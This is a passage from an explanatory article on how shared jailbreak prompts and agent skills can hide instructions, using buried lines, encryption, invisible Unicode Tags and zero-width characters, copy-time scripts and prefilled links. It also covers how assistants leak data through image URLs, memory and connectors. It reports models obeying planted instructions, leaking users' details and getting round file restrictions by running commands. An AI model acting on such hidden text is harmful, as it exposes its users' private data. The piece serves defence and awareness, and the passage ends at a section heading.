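A forum prompt might work the first time someone pastes it and get a model to find a few common types of software flaw, all of which free scanners and weaker models can also find.

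| Criterion | What raises the score | The hypothetical forum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Zero, because other tools find the same flaws |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or tasks | Moderate, because it covers a few types of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models | Fairly high, because it works on the first try |
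| Discoverability | An attacker can get hold of the technique more easily | Full score, because it is on a public forum |

The prompt is therefore CJS-0, and the last three rows don't count. If it gave attackers even a small advantage over other tools, those rows would count, and the public post would raise the total. This is because the discoverability criterion measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Anyone who looks can find a prompt on a forum, so it scores higher than one that a trusted researcher has reported in confidence, which scores zero.

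Capability gain can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0, since Anthropic says weaker models could match it. The rating therefore depends heavily on which models are used for comparison, and a company assessing its own model has a reason to choose a flattering comparison. Severity scores could also fall only because all the models on the market have become more dangerous.

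The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already proposed a different arrangement in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published while Fable 5 was still offline. Two government bodies would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and judge its severity themselves. The proposal also has four criteria, most of which overlap with Anthropic's. The main addition is "depth", which covers whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. This distinction seems useful because an agent can act on a harmful answer as well as write one.

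The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of rating ordinary software flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the framework's criteria, which makes it similar to Anthropic's draft.

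Anthropic's scale measures how much a jailbreak could help someone attack other people's systems. It leaves out the risk to the person who pastes the prompt, so a prompt rated CJS-0 could still contain hidden instructions.

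## How a harmless-looking prompt can hide instructions

The office worker could get some protection by reading all forty lines of the forum prompt before pasting it, which would catch a careless attacker. But the text on a screen can differ from the text that reaches the model, and even when they match, a person may read an instruction without recognising it.

### A line in a long prompt

The simplest way to hide an instruction is to write it in plain English in a part of a long text where few people will look. The text seems to be about something else, but the model processes all of it, including the instruction.

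*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Samoilenko, gives a harmless example from 2023. Samoilenko gave ChatGPT an ordinary question and a passage about raccoons. The passage contained an instruction, placed in the middle, to add the numbers from 1 to 10 to the answer, and ChatGPT followed it. Tricks like this sometimes failed, because ChatGPT's replies varied between attempts and depended on where the instruction appeared. Newer models may be better at ignoring a stray instruction in a passage about animals. One hidden in an unlock prompt is harder for them to pick out, because the prompt consists almost entirely of instructions and none looks out of place.

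Human readers also find hidden instructions harder to spot in a jailbreak. Microsoft (2026) advises people to check prompts for phrases such as "remember", "always" and "from now on", which could change what an assistant keeps in its memory. This is good advice for a request to summarise an article, but it helps less with a jailbreak, since many jailbreaks are already full of such phrases.

Chat software can also make a buried line harder to find afterwards. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, which showed only the opening lines of long messages above a "show more" control. The researchers started their message with a cheerful request for a picture made of keyboard characters and put the malicious part in the hidden text. The user saw a harmless request, followed by the picture.

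In one version, the folded part contained instructions for the model to follow later in the session. When the user asked for a program, the model added code that connected the user's computer to the attacker's. Trying a prompt once is therefore a poor test of whether it is safe, because the first reply may be normal even if the prompt causes harm an hour later.

Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) found that even ordinary-looking prose can hide an instruction. It recommends being as careful about pasting web text into a chatbot as about opening a downloaded program.

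### Text that people can see but not understand

An author can also leave an instruction in full view, in a form that most people can't read. Base64, for example, is a standard way of writing data using only letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns "Reply VIOLET" into "UmVwbHkgVklPTEVU". A person may take this string for an access key, especially in a prompt that promises to unlock something, but many models can decode it without help. A foreign language can also hide an instruction, because the model may be able to read it when the person pasting the prompt can't.

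These disguises are weak because a free decoder or translator will remove them. Encryption is stronger. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), an August report by the security company Adversa AI, describes a text containing an encrypted instruction, its key and a request to decrypt it. A model can decode base64 by itself, but it has to write and run a short program to decrypt properly encrypted text. The program then outputs the instruction.

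Many safety filters check incoming text without running any code, so the instruction is still scrambled when they check it. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, compares this to hiding the instruction in a language that the security system can't read. Adversa AI also argues that models give more weight to the output of their own code than to text from a web page or a user, so they are more likely to follow an instruction that arrives this way.

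The researchers tried it on two products. Grok, xAI's chatbot, read the encrypted text on a web page the user had asked it to summarise, then sent private details to the researchers' server. Google's Gemini received the encrypted text in the user's own message and wrote material it normally refuses to produce. The Gemini test is closer to the office worker's situation, except that the person typing the message knew what it was for.

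Adversa AI told xAI about the problem on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. By then the attack worked much less often on Gemini, but Adversa couldn't determine why. The company, which sells software meant to stop this kind of attack, gives no success rates for either product, so its report shows that the method can work but not how often. A block of random-looking characters with a request to decrypt it should also make a careful reader suspicious, even if they can't tell what it contains.

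Some prompts are machine-generated gibberish, like the one that extracted the job applicant's details in Fu and colleagues' study. To make one, a program repeatedly changes small pieces of a text and keeps the changes that make a model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. The result can look like a damaged file, with stray words and punctuation in no sensible order, yet the model responds as if it had received a clear instruction. A translator or decoder can't help, because the string never contained a readable message. Attackers tune these strings for particular models, so a model update may break them.

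### Characters that do not appear on the screen

Other methods hide instructions in characters that readers can't see. Computers store text as numbers, and a standard called Unicode assigns a number to each character. The letter "R" is number 82, which programmers write in base 16 as U+0052. Unicode also includes characters with no visible shape of their own, such as those that control how neighbouring letters join. Copying a text usually copies these characters too, and a model can receive them like any others.

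The Tags block, a group of Unicode characters, contains an invisible counterpart for each basic English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Adding E0000 (in base 16) to a character's number gives the number of its counterpart, so "R" (U+0052) becomes U+E0052. These characters once marked the language of a text and now form part of some emoji. Software that doesn't support them is supposed to display nothing.

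Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates hidden text with a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A program that lists every character finds twelve more between them, beginning with "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L" and spelling out "Language Log". Some of the blog's readers saw a row of accented letters and boxes because their browsers misread the file, but users can't rely on getting such an accidental warning.

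Another method uses just two invisible characters as the 0 and 1 of binary code. Each letter takes eight of them. "R" is 01010010 in binary, so it becomes eight characters that take up no space on the screen.

A third method uses variation selectors, Unicode characters that can change how the character before them looks but have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), there are 256 of them. That is the same as the number of values a byte (the basic unit of stored data) can have, so a prompt writer can number the selectors from 0 to 255 and use each one to represent a byte.

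| How the author writes it | The letter "R" | "Reply VIOLET" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | U+0052 | 12 visible characters |
| Tags block | U+E0052 | 12 invisible characters |
| Zero-width binary | 01010010, using one invisible character for 0 and another for 1 | 96 invisible characters |
| Variation selectors | The 83rd selector | 12 invisible characters |

In January 2024 Riley Goodside, who studies how models respond to prompts, pasted a simple text into ChatGPT, and an invisible instruction in the text made ChatGPT create an image, according to Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*. The blog suggests that models can read invisible characters because some of them appeared in the training data.

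People can also spread invisible characters by accident, since a forum user who copies and reposts a prompt may pass on the hidden part too. Some websites prevent this. According to a Language Log post, the blogging software WordPress seems to remove Tags characters. Screenshots prevent it too, because someone who retypes a prompt from a picture can copy only the visible text.

### How often models follow invisible text

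A model that receives an invisible instruction won't necessarily act on it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested this with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model counted as following the instruction only if its reply contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Graves used both Tags characters and zero-width binary, and graded 8,308 replies from five models, with and without a tool for running code.

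| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because a model that can run code doesn't have to recognise the hidden words directly. It can write a few lines of Python that reliably convert the characters back into letters.

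These figures combine very different conditions. In three of the four versions of the test, the system prompt included a notice that the text contained hidden characters, and in two of those it also included instructions for decoding them. In the fourth version, which gave no hint, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and 0% to 11% of the time with it. With both a hint and the tool, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. The high rates therefore mostly show what models can do once someone has pointed out the hidden text.

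How often the models followed hidden instructions also depended on how the instructions were hidden. With hints and the code tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in zero-width binary and almost none of those written in Tags characters. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed all the Tags instructions but only 48% to 68% of the binary ones. An attacker who didn't know which model the victim used could include both encodings.

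Aggressive wording had mixed results for the attacker. When Graves replaced the mild instruction with one that told the model to ignore all previous instructions, Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, but Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often. Graves suggests that those two models had learned to resist this familiar phrase.

For a hidden instruction on a web page, the low rates without a hint are probably the best guide, because the page's author can't write in the assistant's system prompt. But whoever writes a forum prompt also writes its visible text, and could use it to tell the model that there is something to decode. The office worker would then send the hint and the hidden instruction in one message, which the model has good reason to obey.

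That is an inference, because Graves gave hints only in the system prompt, which is meant to outrank the user's messages. A hint in the user's message might work less well. It would also be visible, partly defeating the purpose of hiding the rest, although a line about decoding might not stand out in a prompt full of technical-sounding commands. Someone who expects nobody to read the prompt has little need for encoding or hints and can just bury an instruction in the middle.

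Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models. A stronger model may decode hidden text more easily, but it may also be more likely to detect that something is wrong. The test also used only harmless instructions, and a model that follows an instruction to reply with the word "violet" might still refuse to forward someone's email.

### Which products remove the characters

A provider can keep a model from obeying instructions hidden in invisible characters by deleting those characters before the model sees them. In autumn 2025 the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with text written in Tags characters. According to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, the method worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but failed on ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, which clean up their input in some way.

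Google declined to treat the result as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", that is, tricking people. This is partly right, since an attacker who can get someone to paste invisible text can probably get them to paste a long visible text. But invisible characters prevent people from checking the text, which they could do if it were visible.

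FireTail (2026) later tried hiding text behind an emoji. This worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek's better result doesn't show that its developer had fixed the earlier problem, because the two tests used different kinds of hidden text. Any of the companies could also have changed its filters since these tests.

FireTail found that the Claude chatbot resisted invisible Tags characters, but Graves's results show Claude models decoding them. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, which demonstrates hidden text in the instruction packages that people share for AI agents, also lists Claude among the models known to interpret these characters. The filter is probably part of the chatbot product, and the interface for programmers, which Graves used, may not apply it. If so, a user can't assume that a model that is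 safe in its own app is as safe inside another company's email tool.

Graves points out that removing every zero-width character would damage text in some Indian scripts, as well as emoji made by joining several others. Filters can avoid this by looking for the long, unusual sequences that hidden messages need. Tags characters have so few legitimate uses that removing them shouldn't cause trouble for most users.

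In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested whether twelve assistants would follow an instruction, planted in a web page's visible wording, to recommend a certain pair of earbuds. One obeyed and three warned the user. The testers made the instruction as obvious as possible, so the result is weak evidence about subtler ones. The result may also not apply to pasted prompts, which reach the assistant as its user's own words.

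### Text added at the moment of copying

Someone who carefully reads a prompt on a website may still paste something different, because the page can run a script that changes the text when a visitor copies it. Publishers sometimes use such scripts to add a link or a copyright notice. Samoilenko used one to add an instruction for ChatGPT.

The person copies and pastes what looks like a normal passage, and the model receives it with an extra instruction attached. The addition is in plain text, so anyone who rereads the message after pasting it can find it. Samoilenko recommends a quick look as the first precaution, but people rarely proofread something they believe they have just read. A "copy prompt" button makes it even easier for a website to add an instruction, because the visitor doesn't select any text and so has less idea of what to expect.

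A page can also hide an instruction inside the passage, such as in tiny white letters on a white background. A user who copies the whole passage copies those letters too. They usually appear at normal size and in a normal colour in the chat box, so this trick also depends on the user not looking. If the page instead added invisible characters during copying, the user would not see them even in the chat box.

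Samoilenko tested the attack on the 14 March 2023 version of ChatGPT, trying to leak parts of the conversation through an image. The attack was unreliable, and getting ChatGPT to reveal passwords or access keys was much harder than getting it to repeat earlier prompts. Willison (2023) adds that OpenAI started to mitigate the problem in December 2023. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT displayed images, which the leak depended on, but no chatbot company can remove the normal browser function that the copying trick uses.

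### Links that fill in the prompt

A link can also carry a prompt. Many assistants let a web address include text that appears in the message box when the user opens the link. This is useful for bookmarks and "Summarize with AI" buttons, but it also means the user may send a message they didn't write.

Companies already use this to influence what assistants recommend. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance and health. Users saw a button or link offering a summary. The prompt behind it contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising. If the assistant complied, its advice could favour the company long afterwards.

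Every case Microsoft found involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers, and one of those businesses sold security products. Free software makes these buttons easy to add to a website, and its makers advertise it as a "growth hack". The researchers counted attempts but don't say how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the claim. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own Copilot.

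The instructions in these links were easy to miss, but a user could find them in the web address or the message box. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude's website that let an attacker hide instructions from the message box too. In a harmless demonstration, the box showed only "summarize the news", but the model also received a request for ten jokes about horses, inside formatting code that the box didn't display. The full message appeared in the chat only after the user sent it, when the assistant might already have acted on it. Luz also found that an attacker could place a Google advert that showed Claude's real web address but led to the prepared link. Anthropic has fixed both problems.

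Some links have sent a prompt before the user could review it. The attack on Claude Desktop that used folded messages began with a link that opened the app and sent the prompt automatically. Since version 1.1.2321, the app fills in the prompt and waits for the user to send it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the personal version of Microsoft Copilot. When a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link, Copilot immediately ran the attacker's prompt. BeyondMachines, a security news site, says Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, but Varonis later found a comparable attack on that version too.

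Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched on 18 August 2026. Varonis knows of no case in which criminals used it. *Reprompt* says that a prompt in a link's address ran as soon as the page loaded, but *CoSnitch* says that the prompt only filled in the box and needed a second, undocumented setting to run automatically. Microsoft may have changed the behaviour between the two sets of tests. Either way, users can't safely assume that a prompt in a link will run only after they press Enter.

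The attack in *Reprompt* also kept most of its instructions out of the starting prompt. That prompt told Copilot to contact the attacker's server, which supplied more instructions based on each of Copilot's replies. Reading the whole starting prompt wouldn't have revealed what instructions the server would send. A pasted prompt could use the same method if the assistant can open web pages. It would need only one ordinary-looking request to open a page and follow the steps there, and the attacker could change those steps even after other people had read the page and called the prompt safe.

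## How a pasted prompt reaches private data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions for stealing data through an instruction hidden in a prompt: the assistant can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

The office worker's mailbox meets the first condition, and the forum prompt meets the second once the worker pastes it. The third is easy to overlook because many ordinary features meet it. An assistant can pass data to a stranger's server by sending an email, but also by opening a web page, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

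Removing any one of these conditions stops this kind of theft, but other harms are still possible. An assistant that can't send anything out can still delete files or repeat advice that an attacker wrote. An assistant with no private data to leak might still make an unwanted hotel booking, one of the possible effects Fu and colleagues list. An assistant that reads only trustworthy text can still delete the wrong file.

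### How Alice's details left the chat

Alice, the invented job applicant in Fu and colleagues' study, gave the assistant a letter containing her private data along with the prompt. The data was then stolen through an image, and the theft didn't need a mailbox or any other connected account.

Many chatbots can show images in their replies. The model writes the image's web address, and the user's browser requests the image from that server. Whoever runs the server can see the full address requested, so they can read any private data it contains. Alice's prompt made LeChat pick out her personal details and write them into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Her browser requested the image automatically, which gave the attacker her name, phone number, postcode, email address and a job title, as well as her IP address. The image was a single transparent pixel, so the reply looked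 empty.

The researchers attacked LeChat, the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM and an agent they had built themselves on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. Some of their prompts collected keywords from any conversation, and others looked for personal details. They tested the second kind on 25 real conversations about jobs, visas and other applications, in which they had replaced any blacked-out details with invented ones. Each conversation contained 7.4 personal details on average. The most effective prompt against Mistral's model gave these results:

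| Measure | Mistral's open model, on the researchers' computers | Live LeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a working image request | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the items sent that were personal details from the chat | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of the chat's personal details that the request included | 47.0% | 41.2% |

The success rate of nearly 80% in the paper's summary matches the second row, which measures how much of the stolen material was really personal. It does not mean that four in five users lost their data. On the live product, every test conversation leaked something, but the average request contained only about three of the seven or so details available. The second row slightly understates the attack because the prompt also collected some context, such as the fact that someone was applying for a visa, and the scoring counted this as an error.

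ChatGLM gave less consistent results. One prompt produced a working request 96% of the time but never sent any personal details. Another did so 92% of the time, and about a third of what it sent was personal. On LeChat, a plain English version of the instructions worked only 44% of the time, so the unreadable version was both more reliable and harder to recognise.

Fu and colleagues reported this attack to Mistral on 9 September 2024, and four days later the company stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside servers. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. They first contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September, and that team had only just started on a fix when the researchers finished the paper. Willison (2024) says in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that all chat interfaces should restrict images this way. Mistral's change blocked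 one way of sending the data out, but it didn't make the model any better at recognising a malicious prompt.

### Memory and earlier chats

Alice lost only what was in that conversation. A user whose assistant has a memory can lose more, because a new chat may contain private information before the user has typed anything. Tenable's *HackedGPT novel AI vulnerabilities open the door for private data leakage* explains that ChatGPT adds its stored memories to the system prompt of later chats. The feature is on by default, and ChatGPT may save details it identifies as important without being asked.

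Two attacks from 2026 show what this can expose. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the encrypted instructions that worked on Grok could leak a user's full chat history. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul built a web page that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

Memory can also carry a malicious instruction into later chats, so the three conditions don't all have to hold on the same day. The office worker might paste the forum prompt on Monday into a chat with nothing private in it and see nothing unusual. On Friday the worker opens a new chat and asks for help with a letter about their salary. The context now contains both the letter and the stranger's instruction, and the worker has no reason to connect the two.

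ChatGPT would later load the saved instruction as part of the system prompt, which models learn to follow over the user's messages. The instruction could then have more authority than when the worker pasted it, although a model may treat a memory as a fact about the user rather than an order.

### Connected drives, code and browsers

A connector gives the assistant access to material that the user never put into a chat. In 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated the risk with Google Drive, as reported in The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. An attacker shares a document with instructions hidden in tiny white text, and the document appears in the victim's drive. When the victim asks ChatGPT for something harmless, such as a summary of a recent meeting, ChatGPT finds the document and follows the instructions. It searches the drive for API keys,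 which are passwords that programs use, and sends them to an outside server.

OpenAI quickly patched this version of the attack, which could send only small amounts of data, enough for an API key or a link but not a whole document. In May 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. Opening such an email could load an image and leak data through the image's address. That data could include a link from Microsoft's OneDrive storage that lets anyone, including the attacker, download a whole file without logging in.

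Zenity's attacker had to get a document into the drive and then wait for the victim to ask a suitable question. A pasted prompt would make both steps unnecessary, because it could contain the instruction to search.

An assistant that can run code can also use it to get around restrictions on its other tools. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor planted instructions in a web page made to look like a software guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity, running a Gemini model, read the page, then collected login details for a cloud account and sent them out through its browser. The default settings were supposed to stop Gemini from opening the file that held those details, but Gemini read the file by running a command.

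Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading what the user sees on another. An agent inside the browser can get around this, because it may be able to read pages from any site where the user is logged in and then send requests to another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of typical designs, which may also let the agent read files and browsing history. In a 2025 demonstration by the browser company Brave, sending the AI browser Fellou to a malicious page was enough to make it open the user's Gmail and leak the subject line of a recent email.

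### Agents that act on their own

Such access used to be mainly for programmers and other enthusiasts, but consumer products now offer it. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots on 2 December from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. Dots can also act without being asked, so a bad instruction could take effect when the user isn't watching. Meta's rival agent, Muse, attracted more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

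To try to limit the damage, Meta designed its system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Each user gets a separate computer in the cloud, and the agent runs in an isolated part of it, where it never sees the real passwords for connected accounts. All contact with the outside world goes through a separate checking system called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Meta also offers up to $130,000 for reporting a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests the company doesn't expect to have found every problem itself.

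On 20 November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could get through these protections. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, reports that the researchers copied a test user's conversations and memories to an outside server without triggering an approval request. They could also change the memories, and eventually reached the store of login details for connected accounts. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) adds that the flaws made it possible to take over the user's cloud computer.

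NebuSec says that the attack affected no real users and that Meta fixed the flaws before the research came out. Two days after publication, Meta hadn't publicly confirmed this. The researchers had to combine three software flaws, beginning with one in Muse's built-in browser, so the result doesn't show that a pasted prompt could expose the same data. If anything, it suggests that Meta's design makes theft harder, since manipulating the model wasn't enough. But a user who connects several accounts to one agent also relies on the security of all the ordinary software around the model.

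### How often agents leak data

Individual demonstrations show that a leak is possible but not how likely it is. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured that likelihood with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. The tests used AgentDojo's fictional bank, where an agent handles payments and answers questions about a customer's account. As the agent worked through 16 tasks, it came across a planted message, disguised as an urgent note from the customer, that asked it to email personal details to the attacker.

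The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack worked about 20% of the time on most of them and 40% of the time on the open model Llama 4. These are averages over four versions of the message, which differed in whether they asked for a password and what else they asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the message asked for other details but no password, but five of the six models never complied when it asked for only a password.

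The models seem to have detected that a password was sensitive, but not that the email was an attempt to steal data. Asking for other details as well sometimes weakened that protection. When the message asked for a password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%. When it asked for two other details, four of the six models leaked a password in at least some cases.

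Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks of their own and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack now worked about 15% of the time. It succeeded most often when the customer's real request was about account information, login details or security alerts, and less often when the customer wanted to make a payment. A malicious request for data is probably harder to notice when the agent is already looking up data for its user.

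The researchers also tested several defences on GPT-4o. One scans the material that tools return and stops the agent if it detects an attack. Another repeats the user's instructions after every tool call, and a third limits the agent to the tools it needs for the task. On the original 16 tasks, the first two reduced the attack success rate to zero and the third reduced it to 3.1%. None stopped every attack on the larger set of tasks, although the scanner and the tool limit came close. The scanner also made the agent considerably worse at the user's tasks.

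The study assumes that users don't copy prompts from untrusted sources, but the office worker does. The defences would probably be weaker in that case. A scanner that checks only what the tools return would miss the forum prompt, and repeating the user's instructions would repeat the stranger's instructions too. Even the tool limit might not help, because the agent would choose its tools after reading a prompt that called for the wrong ones.

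Newer agents can do much better against planted messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that approves or blocks actions instead of asking the user each time. In July 2026 the company Trajectory Labs tested it on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with malicious text in material the agent read. According to Willison's notes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

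That is a large improvement, even though the two studies used different tasks and attacks. Willison would like more independent confirmation, since Anthropic commissioned the test. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that an agent installs during seemingly routine setup. The result is weak evidence about pasted prompts, because they come from the user, and a programming agent may behave differently from one that manages a mailbox. The improvement makes Alizadeh and colleagues' percentages out of date for the best current agents, but nobody seems to have published comparable figures for pasted prompts.

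### What providers block

Since models can't reliably detect malicious instructions, providers have mostly focused on blocking the routes by which private data can leave. Restricting images is the clearest success. It stopped the attack on LeChat completely, and it works even when the model fails to detect the attack. Users lose little, because most chatbots can do without images from unknown servers.

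Deciding which servers to trust is difficult. Microsoft 365 Copilot filtered links and loaded images only from approved sites, but in 2025 the security company Aim Labs found gaps in both protections. One approved site could pass data on to an attacker. Willison describes a similar problem at Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Salesforce's approved list still included a web domain that the company had allowed to expire. Researchers registered the domain, and Salesforce's agent sent them information about sales leads. Both companies have fixed these flaws.

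Anthropic lets Claude open web addresses that the user typed or that came up in a web search, but not ones that Claude made up. This stops Claude from adding private data to the end of an attacker's address. Paul got around this restriction in 2026 because Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Anthropic removed that ability. Willison points out that the rule also allows addresses in a user's message, which can contain text from someone else. If the forum prompt included a web address, the assistant could presumably open it and read more instructions there, though it still couldn't attach the worker's emails to the address.

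OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that the mode doesn't keep malicious instructions out of the context, so they could still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't meant for everyone, because it makes some features less useful.

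These measures cover only what each provider controls. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking assistants to outside tools, lets users combine tools from many sources. One tool might read private files and another might post to a public website, and each could be reasonably safe without the other. Willison argues that no provider can protect people who combine all three conditions themselves.

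The other common defence is for the assistant to ask the user before doing something risky. This can work if the requests are clear and rare, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session it asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

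People may be more careful with their own mailbox than with a task in a paid study, and Anthropic had a reason to publicise a comparison that favours its product. Still, the office worker would find such a request hard to judge. Having just pasted a prompt to unlock hidden features, they expect the assistant to do something unusual, and may take a request to open an unfamiliar website as a sign that the prompt is working.

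## How often shared prompts and agent skills are malicious

The attacks described so far show what a malicious prompt could do to the office worker, but not how likely the worker is to come across one. Most were demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own test accounts. Malicious prompts and skills found in circulation are better evidence of how common the danger is, but they don't show that anyone was harmed, because they can sit online unused.

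### Forum prompts

Almost all the available evidence on publicly posted jailbreaks and unlock prompts comes from demonstrations. The theft of Alice's details is probably the best-known example, and both 9to5Mac's *PSA* and Cluley's *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data* (2024) reported it as a discovery by researchers, not as a crime. The attack on Grok that Arntz covered in August 2026 was also a demonstration.

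The closest thing to malicious prompts in circulation is the set Microsoft's researchers found behind "Summarize with AI" links. Some people will clearly publish prompts that work against the user when they benefit from it, but these prompts came from ordinary businesses, and none was a jailbreak posted on a forum.

The share of forum prompts that are malicious is unknown, because nobody seems to have audited a large collection of them for hidden instructions. Shen and colleagues tested whether the jailbreaks they collected got round refusals, not whether they also harmed the person using them. The share may well be tiny, but the shortage of reported cases is only weak evidence of that, since victims may not notice the theft, as in Alice's case.

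### Why agent skills are the nearest comparison

An agent skill is a shareable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Its main part is a text file, usually named SKILL.md, which the agent reads and follows when the user's request matches the skill's description. Like a prompt copied from a forum, a shared skill gives the user's assistant instructions written by a stranger. Skills are much easier to count than forum prompts because public registries list thousands of them. Much of the evidence on malicious skills comes from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent.

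A skill can usually do more damage than a prompt pasted into an ordinary chat. Once a user installs a skill, the agent can load it again for later tasks and run any scripts that come with it. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44.1% of ClawHub's skills include scripts. According to the security company Snyk (2026), a skill inherits the agent's permissions, which in OpenClaw can include running commands, changing files and sending messages. In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub without a security review.

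### Snyk's audit

That month, Snyk's researchers scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) report that 76 were malicious, or about 1.9% if each counts as a separate skill, and that 534, or 13.4%, had at least one critical issue.

The two figures differ because people confirmed the 76 by hand, while an automated scanner produced the 534. The scanner reported a "critical issue" when it detected what looked like a deceptive instruction, malicious code or a suspicious download. The researchers didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so the true number of malicious ones could be above 76 and still far below 534. They also counted copies republished under a new name or account as separate skills. One party had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern, so there were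 fewer distinct attacks than skills counted.

Snyk's headline gave a third figure, 1,467 "malicious payloads", but the table below it lists 76. The 1,467 are skills with a security issue of any severity, including careless handling of passwords by honest developers. In *MalSkills*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their own cases by hand but repeated Snyk's mistake of calling the 1,467 malicious payloads.

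### How many warnings are false alarms

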